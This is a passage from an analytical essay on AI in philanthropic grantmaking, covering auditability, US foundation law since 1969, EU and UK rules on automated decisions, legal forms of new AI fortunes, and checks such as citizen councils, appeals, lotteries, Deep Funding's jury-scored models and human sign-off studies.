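### Could AI decisions be easier to check?

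Supporters of AI in grantmaking can reasonably reply to much of this that an AI system can store every application, instruction and answer, whereas a programme officer's hunch leaves no record. Staff can also rerun a decision. They could change the clinics' location in the proposal from Zambia to Canada, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changed. An officer who remembers the first version can't give a fresh opinion on the second. A foundation can also test a system before it affects anyone, as la Caixa did in 2022.

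The humanities case partly supports this reply. A spreadsheet of more than 1,100 rows preserved ChatGPT's answers, so lawyers could question McDonald about them one at a time, and he agreed that several did not justify cancelling a grant. The officials' own judgement was harder to examine. Fox had labelled one group "Craziest Grants" and could explain the label only as a reflection of his and his colleague's subjective views.

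For a log to be this useful, a foundation has to keep the full application, the exact instructions, the settings and the version of the model. It also needs continued access to that version, which an outside supplier may withdraw. Because the same model can answer differently on different days, auditors should run each test several times. After Google's accident, they would be unwise to rely on the model's own explanation. It is safer to change the facts in an application and see which changes affect the score.

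Auditors also need permission to examine a system and to publish what they find. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026), by Gemma Galdon Clavell and Alexandra Magaard, who work with the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes a national child-welfare system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Eticas found that the system in practice detected poverty, and that it often scored children from groups missing from its training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it has never been published. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links people's records across government databases, but was refused access.

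Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in the past decade. They conclude that publication is what turns an audit into accountability. That seems slightly too hopeful, because readers of a published audit may still be unable to change anything. One of their own examples, from Buenos Aires, had consequences because a court was behind it. The court ordered experts to examine a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives. The experts found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and the system was declared unconstitutional.

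Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development agencies and foundations to require independent audits of the AI systems they pay for. Eticas would gain business from this, but the idea is reasonable. Funders have made little use of their leverage so far. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, found 407 US federal grant announcements that funded or encouraged AI, but only nine grant programmes with criteria or conditions specific to it.

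A foundation that owns its AI system usually has no funder above it to impose such a condition. Its trustees would have to commission the audit, agree in advance to publish it, and promise to reopen any rejections the auditors found to be wrong.

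## Would existing foundation law reach decisions made by AI?

American foundation law mostly controls who profits from charitable money and how quickly foundations distribute it. It would therefore apply almost unchanged to a foundation run by AI, but it would seldom affect which grants the foundation made. Trustees who never commissioned an audit of their AI system would usually break no law.

### How Congress came to regulate foundations

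In 1910 John D. Rockefeller's advisers asked Congress to charter the Rockefeller Foundation. Many politicians distrusted a permanent fund with such broad purposes, and President Taft's attorney general opposed the bill. The advisers then offered to cap the endowment at $100 million and to let a panel of nine veto new trustees: the president, the chief justice, the presiding officers of both houses of Congress and the heads of five universities. The House passed this version in 1913, but the Senate never did. New York State chartered the foundation that year without either limit, so Congress's refusal left it with fewer restrictions than the federal charter would have imposed.

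The US Commission on Industrial Relations, usually called the Walsh Commission after its chairman, Frank Walsh, took up the subject between 1913 and 1915. In April 1914, state militia and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow, Colorado, and about twenty people died, many of them children. The Rockefellers controlled the largest mining company involved. Their foundation then hired Mackenzie King, a future Canadian prime minister, to study labour relations, and King also advised the family about the strike. Walsh saw King's study as research done by a charity for its donor's business.

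Walsh and the commission's labour members recommended federal charters for large foundations, with a limit on size, regular inspections and open accounts. They also wanted to bar foundations from spending more than 10% of their principal in a year, whereas today's law sets a minimum for annual spending. The other commissioners disagreed with much of the report, and Congress did not act on it.

The number of foundations grew from 27 in 1915 to more than 4,100 in 1955, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*. Tax law still did not distinguish them from other charities. *The Lesser Foundation Excise Taxes* (Schmalbeck, 2019) describes how a rich family could take a tax deduction for a gift to its own foundation, let the money accumulate and then use it as "something of a family bank", borrowing from it or trading property with it. In 1962 the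 Texas congressman Wright Patman published a critical report on 534 foundations, and the Treasury published its own report in 1965. Both reports found real abuses but concluded that most of the foundations they examined were obeying the law (Philanthropy Roundtable).

The Treasury identified six problems, and Congress dealt with most of them in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. The sixth was that donors and their descendants could control a foundation forever. The Treasury proposed that independent directors take over after 25 years. Congress left out this proposal, which would have done more than any of the others to change who chooses the grants.

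### What the rules catch

The Act enforces its rules with penalty taxes. Other laws add public tax returns and supervision by state attorneys general.

| Rule | What it prevents | If AI chooses the grants | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing | Deals between a foundation and its donor, managers, their families or companies | Applies, and can cover buying AI from the donor's company | Favouritism that brings insiders no money |
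| Payout | Hoarding | Applies | Who gets the money |
| Excess business holdings | Using a foundation to control a company | Applies | Control over a field of research |
| Risky investments | Gambling with the endowment | Applies to investing, not to grants | Shares the donor gave |
| Barred spending | Lobbying, election campaigns and payments that serve no charitable purpose | Applies, with extra rules for choosing individuals | Organisations the foundation turned down |
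| Public tax returns | Secret grants | Applies | Refusals and the reasons for them |
| State attorneys general | Theft, waste and misuse of charitable money | Applies, and investigators could demand the system's logs | An honest but poor choice of cause |

The self-dealing rule prohibits a founder from buying property from their foundation, even at full price. *Private Foundations*, a guide for auditors at the IRS, the US tax agency, gives the example of a founder who pays a foundation $25,000 for a flat worth $250,000. The penalty starts at 10% of the flat's full value, or $25,000, and applies again each year until someone corrects the deal.

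The same rule could prevent a foundation from paying for its donor's AI. If a donor and close relatives hold more than 35% of the votes in an AI company, that company generally counts as an insider too, and the foundation cannot normally buy its products. The foundation could accept them for free, which would keep the donor from making money on the arrangement, but the donor's model would still choose the grants.

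Automation could also weaken the penalties on individuals. A foundation owes the first penalty automatically, although the tax agency can often excuse it if the foundation had a reasonable cause and corrected the problem (IRS's *Private foundation excise taxes*). Managers owe a penalty only if they knowingly took part. If a foundation makes a $1 million grant for lobbying, it owes $200,000, and a manager who approved the grant knowing it was improper owes up to $10,000. If an AI system approved the grant and no manager looked at it, managers would probably owe nothing, and the whole penalty would come out of money meant for charity. A manager who then refused to help correct the mistake could still face a penalty.

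The payout rule originally required a foundation to distribute the greater of its investment income or 6% of its assets. Congress replaced this with a flat 5% in 1981. A foundation that falls short by $10 million owes $3 million at first. Reasonable costs of making grants count towards the 5%, so the cost of an AI system normally would too.

Together, a foundation and its insiders can usually own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The limit rises to 35% if outsiders control the company. Foundations have at least five years to sell shares they were given. Schmalbeck thinks Congress should repeal the ownership limit because the self-dealing and payout rules already prevent most of the abuse and the limit discourages owners of family businesses from giving.

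The rule on risky investments has less effect than its name suggests. Schmalbeck compares it to a "precious antique" that foundation managers find more amusing than frightening. Auditors look closely at practices such as short selling and trading with borrowed money, but they judge an investment by how sensible it was when the foundation made it. Donated shares are generally exempt, so a foundation could keep an endowment entirely of donated AI shares without breaking the rule, even though a crash might force it to stop funding its grantees.

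The rules on barred spending come closest to regulating how a foundation chooses. A foundation may pay for individuals to study or travel only if it selects them on "an objective and nondiscriminatory basis", under a procedure the tax agency has approved in advance. The approval covers later grants only if the procedure stays materially the same, so a foundation that replaced its scholarship committee with an AI system might have to apply again. The new application would give an official a good opportunity to ask about bias, such as the penalty for stigmatised needs that Lukk found.

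Most grants, however, go to organisations. If a foundation approved the Zambian clinics' request for $300,000, it would generally have to establish that they were equivalent to an American public charity, or investigate them beforehand and collect reports on the spending. It would have no such duties if it rejected the request. The clinics could learn from the foundation's public tax returns who got the money, but not why their request was rejected.

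The Carnegie Institution's eugenics office, whose work helped states to sterilise tens of thousands of people, might have passed every test in the 1969 rules if they had been in force. It spent its money on research, which the law treats as charitable, and its leaders weren't using it to enrich themselves. Harry Laughlin's testimony to Congress might have passed as technical advice if a committee had asked for it in writing. The Supreme Court added an important limit on unfairness in 1983, when it upheld the tax agency's decision to deny tax exemption to private schools that discriminated by race. But that ruling concerns practices that violate a firmly established public policy, so it doesn't apply to a foundation that merely picks a bad priority.

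The rules produce few penalties. The United States has roughly 100,000 foundations. According to Schmalbeck's figures, in 2017 they paid about $8.4 million for failing to distribute the required minimum, $1.6 million for prohibited spending and less than $400,000 for excess business holdings. These small sums could mean that most foundations obey the rules or that auditors rarely check. Foundations also pay a tax on their investment income, which Congress justified partly as a way to fund their supervision. That tax raised $665 million in 2015, about 14% of the IRS's entire enforcement budget. Schmalbeck finds it hugely implausible that foundations accounted for that much of the agency's work.

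### What trustees may hand over to a machine

State law also imposes a duty of care, which requires trustees to make decisions in good faith and with reasonable attention. Courts rarely reverse a decision just because it turned out badly. A trustee is usually safe after spending an afternoon questioning a poor strategy, but is in a weaker position after signing a list of 500 grants without reading it.

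Directors of a nonprofit corporation can generally rely on reports from employees, board committees and outside experts whom they reasonably trust. It is unclear whether an AI model fits any of these categories, but the employee or vendor who presents its output may. The directors' defence would therefore depend on whether that person had tested the system and could explain its limits.

Investment law offers a clearer model. Every state except Pennsylvania has adopted a uniform law on managing charitable funds that lets a charity hand its investments to an outside manager. The charity must choose the manager carefully, set the terms and periodically review the results. For an AI grantmaker, these duties would mean testing the system before buying it, deciding which grants it may settle alone and regularly rereading some of its refusals. The law covers investments, not grants, so a foundation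 could follow this practice but an attorney general couldn't simply enforce it.

English law is stricter for some charities. The Trustee Act 2000 lets the trustees of a charitable trust appoint agents to carry out their decisions, invest assets and raise funds. It does not extend this power to choosing who benefits, so trustees who want to delegate that choice need a power from elsewhere, usually the charity's governing document. Many large charities are companies, and whether they can delegate the choice depends mainly on their articles of association.

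In a short 2024 blog post, the Charity Commission for England and Wales advised that trustees' existing duties cover AI, and that trustees remain responsible for decisions and should not leave them to AI alone. At the time, the regulator did not plan separate guidance. Its advice would rule out a fully AI-run foundation, but trustees could still let a system screen out most applicants if they kept a real check on it. The commission did not explain in the post how much checking is enough.

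### Would European law protect applicants?

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use. The list includes systems that determine access to schools and universities, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits, but not systems that award private grants. The Act could still cover a foundation that handed out benefits on behalf of a government, and it might cover a scholarship that effectively decided who got a university place. It probably does not cover an ordinary scholarship that only helps with living costs.

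For the listed uses, people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. The duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

European data protection law gives individuals stronger rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of software alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European regulators have given university admission as an example of a significant effect, so a scholarship that determines whether someone can afford to study could well qualify. A foundation could still automate the decision with the applicant's explicit consent, but the applicant could then state their case, contest the result and demand that a person review it.

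A foundation cannot avoid these duties just by having an employee sign whatever the system recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a German company that sells credit scores makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender relies heavily on it. La Caixa's screening is probably outside the rule, because its reviewers read each flagged proposal and keep many of them in consideration. If they had kept none for several years, the foundation would have more trouble arguing that people made the decisions.

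Article 22 protects individuals, so a student in Zambia who applied to a Spanish foundation could use it, but the clinics could not. The law covers foundations based in the EU wherever their applicants live. Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions as long as people can challenge them.

### Choosing a legal form

Most of the American rules depend on what kind of body gives the money away.

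| | Private foundation | Public charity | Donor-advised fund | Philanthropic LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum payout | About 5% a year | None | None for each account | None |
| Public list of grants | Yes | Yes, above a small threshold | Only for the sponsoring charity as a whole | No |
| Stake in one company | Usually up to 20%, including insiders' shares | No general limit | Usually up to 20%, including the donor's shares | No limit |
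| Lobbying | Almost entirely barred | Allowed within limits | Sponsoring charity may lobby within limits | Allowed |
| Can the donor take the money back? | No | No | No | Usually |

The difference is large for the new AI fortunes. A private foundation with $130 billion in investments, the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in 2025, would have to distribute about $6.5 billion a year, while an LLC with the same assets would not have to distribute anything.

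The OpenAI Foundation would owe nothing under this rule either if it is still a public charity, the status under which OpenAI's nonprofit has long filed its tax returns. A public charity usually has to show that its support comes from a broad range of sources. If the tax agency reclassified the foundation as a private foundation, the payout rule and the limit on business holdings would both apply. Its 26% stake exceeds the usual 20% limit, and it could not easily claim the higher limit because it controls the company. It might then have to sell at least six percentage points, worth about $30 billion at the 2025 valuation.

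For now, the strongest legal checks on the OpenAI Foundation come from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. They had authority because charitable assets were at stake when OpenAI restructured its business. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on several conditions:

- The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
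- A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of an AI model.
- On safety questions, the company's directors must consider its mission and not shareholders' profits.
- Within a year, the foundation needed at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

These conditions are much stronger than any that attorneys general normally impose on a foundation, but they mostly concern control of the company. They set no minimum payout. They also don't specify how the foundation should choose grants, so it could use OpenAI's models to rank applicants without obviously violating the conditions.

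### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic chose an LLC that it owns entirely, citing "adjustability between different forms of giving". Its main example is help for workers who lose out because of AI. This is a legitimate reason. A private foundation can help people in poverty or distress, but it would struggle to justify paying every accountant or programmer whose wages had fallen, because many of them would not count as charitable recipients. But Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to assess (EconoTimes).

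Who owns the fund matters more than the missing payout, which would have been about $3.75 billion a year on 5% of the company at the November share price. Rockefeller could not take back what he had given to his foundation. Anthropic's board, by contrast, would control the company that owns the fund, and a later board could change the fund's rules unless Anthropic writes binding restrictions into the fund's documents. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees who elect most of the company's directors choose their own successors. Neither these trustees nor the co-founders, who control the vote for the other seats, answer to the fund's recipients.

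Anthropic's promise not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or politics resembles the ban that applies to private foundations, but no tax penalty enforces it. The promise also covers only the fund. The company has a political action committee, which employees pay for through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). The company has also given money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy.

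That donation illustrates Sarah Wolfolds's point that an LLC's transparency is voluntary. News outlets widely assumed that Anthropic's money would support candidates through the group's political committees. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that the terms of the gift prohibited this. Neither Anthropic nor the group had disclosed the restriction, although it might have answered some criticism. A private foundation would have had to list the grant on its public return, though not necessarily the grant's terms.

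Anthropic has promised to report on the fund, and it also has legal duties as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires it to report to its stockholders on that purpose at least every two years. Only stockholders with a large enough holding (in a listed company, at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth) can sue over how the directors strike that balance, so a charity that the fund turned down could not. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects "the real test" to come when that benefit becomes costly.

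### Proposals for reform

Most of the recent American proposals concern delays in getting donated money to charities. Their main target is donor-advised funds, which by 2024 held nearly $230 billion in almost 2 million accounts, according to Fortune (2024). In November 2023 the Treasury proposed rules to define these funds more clearly and penalise payments that improperly benefit donors. The rules didn't include a minimum payout, and the Treasury had still not finalised them two years later.

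Supporters of donor-advised funds say a minimum payout is unnecessary because the funds already pay out a much larger share of their assets each year than foundations do (Congressional Research Service, *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)*, 2022). The economist James Andreoni and the law professor Ray Madoff have argued that the usual payout figures overstate how much reaches working charities. Some accounts also pay out nothing, which an average doesn't show.

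Other proposals would have tightened the rules on foundations:

- A 2021 Senate bill would have stopped foundations from counting relatives' salaries towards the payout. It expired without passing.
- In 2024 the Biden administration proposed that most payments to insiders should not count, nor gifts that a foundation merely parks in a donor-advised fund (Deloitte's *President's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget would add restrictions*). Congress did not adopt the plan.
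- In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise the tax on investment income from 1.39% to as much as 10% for the largest foundations. The Senate removed the increase.

The Institute for Policy Studies has called for a payout of 10%. None of these changes would have required a foundation to disclose that it used AI or to explain a refusal, and the 1969 framework was still in place in late 2026. The Council on Foundations' *Appendix C Congressional Research Service Report Analysis* (2024) found that only three Congressional Research Service reports in the previous three years had specifically discussed foundations. A newer report from early 2026 explains the existing rules against insiders taking improper benefits (EY's *Congressional Research Service issues analysis of private inurement* (2026)).

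Opponents of tighter rules make some reasonable points. A 10% payout would shrink most endowments over time and leave less money for later problems. Forced disclosure can lead to threats against people who donate to unpopular causes, as Philanthropy Roundtable's *S. 1981 Imposes Ineffective and Counterproductive Limits on Private Foundations* argues, though the Roundtable represents donors and has an interest in their privacy. Stricter rules for foundations alone might also push more donors towards LLCs, where outsiders can see even less.

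Their best argument is that politicians may use oversight to punish causes they dislike. Two House committees investigated foundations for supposed communist sympathies in the early 1950s. The 1969 Act was partly a reaction to the Ford Foundation, which had paid for voter registration among Black residents of Cleveland before the city elected Carl Stokes mayor in 1967. Under the Act, a voter registration drive that takes foundation money must generally operate in at least five states and across more than one election. In September 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to investigate the funders of organised political violence, and the New York Times reported that a senior Justice Department official had told prosecutors to plan investigations of George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

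A regulator with the power to judge whether a foundation's priorities were fair could also use a chatbot to sort grants by viewpoint, as officials did when they cancelled the humanities grants.

Congress could require more openness without giving officials the power to judge a foundation's cause. For example, it could require foundations to report on their annual returns how many applicants software rejected without a person reading their proposals. The Treasury's abandoned proposal to require independent directors after 25 years would also avoid giving officials that power, but it would take effect too late for the first few hundred billion dollars of the new AI fortunes.

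## Which checks beyond the law could carry over?

A donor can accept tighter limits than regulators set. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress from the family behind the chemicals company BASF, let 50 residents of Austria decide what to do with €25 million of her inheritance. This was an unusually complete case of participatory grantmaking, in which affected people or ordinary citizens decide some or all of a funder's grants.

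### Fifty strangers and €25 million

The council's organisers wrote to 10,000 people aged 16 or over, picked at random from the national register of residents, and 1,424 volunteered. *Auswahl der Mitglieder des Guten Rats* (Haselmayer, 2024) reports that university graduates were more than twice as common among the volunteers as in the population, while people with only compulsory schooling were less than half as common. A research firm therefore drew the 50 members to match the country on nine characteristics, including age, income and opinion on whether Austria's wealth is fairly distributed. Each group's share of the council differed from its share of the population by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

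The council, called the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung ("Good Council for Redistribution"), met in Salzburg on six weekends between March and June. Eight moderators ran the meetings and academics advised the members, according to CBS News. The €25 million went into a trust account before the first meeting, which made it hard for Engelhorn to change her mind if she disliked the result (Haselmayer and Schindler, *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung*, 2024). The council could not fund political parties, profit-making projects, or unconstitutional or inhumane causes, but was otherwise free to choose (Haselmayer and Schindler, 2024).

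Each member received €1,200 a weekend, and the organisers covered travel, hotels and childcare. The fees alone came to €360,000, or 1.4% of the amount the council gave away. The weekend rate was generous compared with the €100 paid by Austria's citizens' council on climate, but it probably helped recruit people who could not otherwise have given up six weekends.

The members divided the money among 77 organisations. The Irish Times' *Austrian heiress gives away €25m fortune* (2024) reports that women's refuges, homeless shelters and youth projects received six-figure sums, and that €1.07 million went to Attac Austria, which campaigns for economic reform. Kontrast.at (2024) reports that a larger part went to groups that want fairer taxation. Engelhorn campaigns for taxes on wealth, and her project chose the topic and the advisers, so she may have steered the council towards her own views.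 But about 70% of Austrians already thought wealth was unfairly distributed, so a representative group might well have reached similar conclusions with different advisers.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The council commissioned the study of its own members, only 39 of the 50 answered the final survey, and there was no comparison group. Otto Brenner Stiftung, a German trade-union foundation, found that press coverage often focused on Engelhorn instead of the council's arguments. The members represented Austria, not the people the grants were meant to help. Similarly, a council of Seattle residents would give African farmers no more say over a farming programme than those farmers had over AGRA's.

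A council of fifty citizens could not read 50,000 applications, but it could write the criteria that an AI system applies. Those criteria could affect the system's decisions, since Raiyan found that explicit criteria changed how models gave. To control the system, the council would also have to read some complete rejected applications, not just AI-written summaries of the shortlist, and be able to stop payments from the trust account.

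### Votes for recipients

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has financed programmes against the three diseases since 2002, gives recipients permanent votes on its board. Ten of the 20 voting members sit on the donors' side: eight represent governments, one represents companies and one represents private foundations. Of the other ten, seven represent governments in poorer regions, two represent non-governmental organisations and one represents people living with or affected by the diseases.

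If the board cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes on each side. When everyone is present, that means seven of the ten votes on each side, so any four members on the recipients' side can block a decision that all the donors want. Recipients of Gates Foundation grants have no such power over the foundation's board.

But the votes do not oblige donors to pay. In 2011 the board cancelled an entire round of grants because too little money had come in. Representation can also go wrong at the country level, where a committee that includes people affected by the diseases prepares the application. Some members belong to organisations that want the money, and the fund's inspector general reported in 2016 that many of these committees managed conflicts of interest poorly.

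The same voting rule could cover an AI system if the board had to approve the model, its instructions and the score below which it rejects an application. Four members could then block a system that had performed badly on proposals from their regions. They would need test results for each region and independent technical help, because small delegations already struggle to get through the board's papers.

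### Surveys, evaluations and appeals

Foundations ask recipients for their opinions more often than they give them votes. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, surveys grantees in confidence and compares each funder's ratings with those of other funders, usually for a fee of tens of thousands of dollars. The Gates Foundation published a set of its results in 2010. Grantees had told the center that the foundation's decisions were confusing and its staff often unresponsive, which few of them would have risked saying to a programme officer.

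Such surveys are good at finding rude or slow staff but worse at finding a bad strategy, because they mostly reach organisations that the strategy favoured. A foundation that uses AI would learn more by asking rejected applicants whether the stated reasons described their proposals accurately. It can still ignore the answers, or publish only the flattering ones.

Outside evaluators can measure results, but they can't make a funder act on them. The Gates Foundation, for example, kept funding AGRA after Mathematica's evaluation found disappointing results. An evaluation would constrain a funder more if the funder announced in advance which result would end the programme. A foundation that screens proposals with AI might promise to suspend the screening if evaluators found that more than, say, 2% of the rejected proposals deserved a grant.

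Some funders also publish their reasons. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, explains its grants at length and has invited outsiders to forecast how they will turn out. According to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*, three of its researchers, including the person most closely involved in the grant, scored the outsiders' comments without seeing the names. This is unusually open, although GiveWell's own staff still decided which criticisms were good. Funders also tend to publish reasons for the grants they made rather than the ones they refused. An AI system could easily write reasons for every refusal, though they might not be the real reasons for its decisions.

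A right of appeal lets a rejected applicant force a second look. The US National Institutes of Health sends applicants their reviewers' comments and lets them appeal over bias, conflicts of interest, missing expertise or serious factual errors, but not over scientific disagreements alone. If an appeal succeeds, the same application gets a new review, with no guarantee of funding. These limits keep the number of appeals manageable, but an applicant can spend months on an appeal and still be rejected again.

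Appeals could be more useful for AI decisions than for human ones, because a model's mistake is likely to recur. If the Zambian clinics showed that a system had misread their accounts, the foundation could search for every other applicant with accounts in the same format and rescore them. A person who had not seen the original score would have to judge the appeal, because the same model would probably repeat its mistake.

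### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, sometimes fund the outstanding ones, and choose among the rest at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer grants for unconventional research this way since 2013. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Of the 126 who answered, 63% accepted the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% wanted one for other types of grant, and support was higher among people who had won. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it didn't save time in the way supporters often promise.

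The British Academy has used a partial lottery for its small research grants since 2022 and reports a more diverse group of winners. But there was no comparison group, and news of the lottery may have encouraged different people to apply. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots more cautiously, only when its panels cannot separate proposals near the cut-off. Stafford's *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* points to a catalogue of such trials, but there is still little evidence on whether projects chosen by lot produce better or worse research.

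Lotteries are especially attractive when many funders share a model. In the earlier example of ten funders with one model, a worthy project had a 60% chance of rejection by all of them. Suppose each funder also ran its own lottery, which gave every sound project the model had rejected a 10% chance of a grant. The worthy project's chance of getting no grant from any funder would fall to 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 21%. If thousands of rejected projects were sound, the lotteries would be expensive, so most funders could afford to offer only a smaller chance.

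A lottery would also help evaluators. If a foundation funds a few randomly chosen proposals that its system rejected, it can later compare their results with those of the proposals the system selected. The draw has to include proposals the system rated poorly, because if the system decides which proposals are good enough to enter, the lottery only picks among those it already approved.

### A jury that marks the models

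Deep Funding, the scheme for open-source software around Ethereum, tries to control many AI decisions with a small amount of human judgement. One of its organisers compares it to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments and time to mark 100 (*Distilled Human Judgment*). Several AI models mark all 1,000, and the model that comes closest to the teacher's 100 marks sets the grades for the whole class. The models' builders do not know which assignments the teacher has marked, so their models have to do well on all of them.

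Jurors in Deep Funding compare two projects at a time, choosing the more valuable one and saying how many times more valuable it is. In the original contest, a model's error on each pair was the squared difference between the logarithms of its ratio and the juror's. These errors were added up, and the model with the lowest total won. Because the scoring used logarithms, a model that gave double the juror's ratio was penalized as much as one that gave half.

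Suppose two models propose ways to divide $100,000 among four projects:

| Project | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| B | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| D | $30,000 | $0 |

One juror says that A is worth four times as much as B, and another says that B is worth twice as much as C. In base-2 logarithms, which count doublings, those answers are 2 and 1. Model 1 gives A twice as much as B and B twice as much as C, or 1 and 1. Its errors are 1 and 0, so its squared errors total 1² + 0² = 1. Model 2 gives A eight times as much as B and B the same as C, or 3 and 0, so its total is 1² + 1² = 2. Model 1 has the lower total, so it sets all four grants. Project D gets $30,000 instead of nothing, although no juror looked at it.

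In late 2025, the organisers ran a trial with 45 software projects, about 700 comparisons and 30 competing entries, and used the winner's weights to divide money among the projects. They then planned a larger round to distribute $350,000. According to their status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the trial's winning model chose 80 of 201 new candidates, and eligibility rules reduced these to 53. With 44 projects from the trial and the organisers' own project, which they added by hand, the round had 98 projects. When they wrote the report, they had about 500 judgements from 50 people and had not yet settled the payments.

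Early results show that jurors agree about easy cases. kronosapiens (2025), in *Deepfunding Jury Analysis*, looked at pairs of projects that exactly two jurors had judged. The jurors picked the same winner in 89% of pairs when the projects were very different, but in only 63% when both were core Ethereum software. Random guessing would produce agreement half the time. Jurors who thought for longer did not clearly give better answers.

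The jurors' estimates of *how much* better one project was than another caused more trouble. Allan Niemerg, who built the jury's new software, found that the typical juror rated one project five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8 (*Lessons from Building Verdict*). A single juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. Once the organisers combined this with the other answers, Solidity's share came to roughly a quarter of all the money, and nobody knows whether the juror intended that.

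The organisers have since adopted a formula that gives extreme answers less weight, but choosing the formula is also a form of power. David Gasquez, who has competed in the contests, warns that the choice strongly affects which projects get paid, and that there is no agreed way to test whether the resulting division of money is good (Gasquez, in *Deep Funding*).

Deep Funding also shows how easily insiders could capture a jury. In the larger round, a committee of three decides which judgements count, and two of its members come from a guild of developers whose projects are competing for the money. The organisers call the committee a stopgap and have asked for ideas to improve it. Jurors also see AI-written descriptions of the projects and a suggested answer to each comparison. Niemerg based the suggestions on weights that Gasquez had made, and told the model that wrote them to depart from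 those weights less than 10% of the time. This may help jurors who don't know the projects, but it also means that a contestant's work can influence the jurors judging the contest.

The larger round could also be manipulated with money. It sets its payments through a market in which people bet on what the jury will decide, and bigger bets move prices more (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*). A project could bet on itself to raise its price, and so its payment. The organisers reply that it would lose the bet once the jury's scores arrived. But each extra percentage point of the $350,000 is worth $3,500, which could be more than the project lost on the bet.

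A large foundation could still borrow the main idea. It could have several models rank its applications, have an independent jury assess a random sample without seeing the models' answers, and then use the model whose rankings best match the jury's assessments. The jurors would have to be paid or obliged to take part, since only about 20 people completed Niemerg's full set of questions, even after a public launch and a good deal of publicity.

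### A person who signs off

The most common safeguard is to require a person to approve what the AI recommends. In March 2026, more than 40 representatives of research funders compared their practices at meetings run by DORA, an initiative to improve how institutions assess research. Most said their organisations did not let AI judge the scientific merit of proposals. Several organisations used it for administrative matching, and the participants agreed that a person must keep final responsibility.

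*Funding by Algorithm*, the June 2025 handbook by Newman-Griffis and colleagues, offers more detailed advice, drawing on a project with 13 research funders on three continents. It recommends that funders start from their own values when deciding whether to use AI, build the skills to run experiments, and assess each tool within the process where staff will use it.

There are some signs of the handbook's influence. DORA has used it in a practical guide for funders, and researchers followed up the project's interest in matching proposals with reviewers by testing matching software at a conference in London. They analysed 441 submissions and 1,323 reviews, but only after the programme was final. The software's match scores helped to predict how suitable the reviewers felt, and Stafford's verdict on whether it could improve on human matching was "maybe". But the handbook is voluntary, and many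 funders restricted AI before it was published. There is no good evidence yet that funders changed a decision because of it, or that private foundations use it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly could not do. Green argued that human approval could even do harm, since it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets the agency blame a junior employee.

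Newer experiments mostly support Green. The closest to grantmaking took place in 2024 at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports how 228 screeners judged 48 proposals, some with recommendations from GPT-4. Those who had AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave its reasons. Experts behaved much like other screeners. The experiment can't show that the extra rejections were wrong, but it suggests that written reasons make people more willing to agree with the AI, whereas a foundation would want those reasons to help people examine its recommendations more closely.

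In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among job applicants. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they picked candidates of different races about equally often. When the AI favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. Expertise offers limited protection against bad AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those given correct AI advice scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

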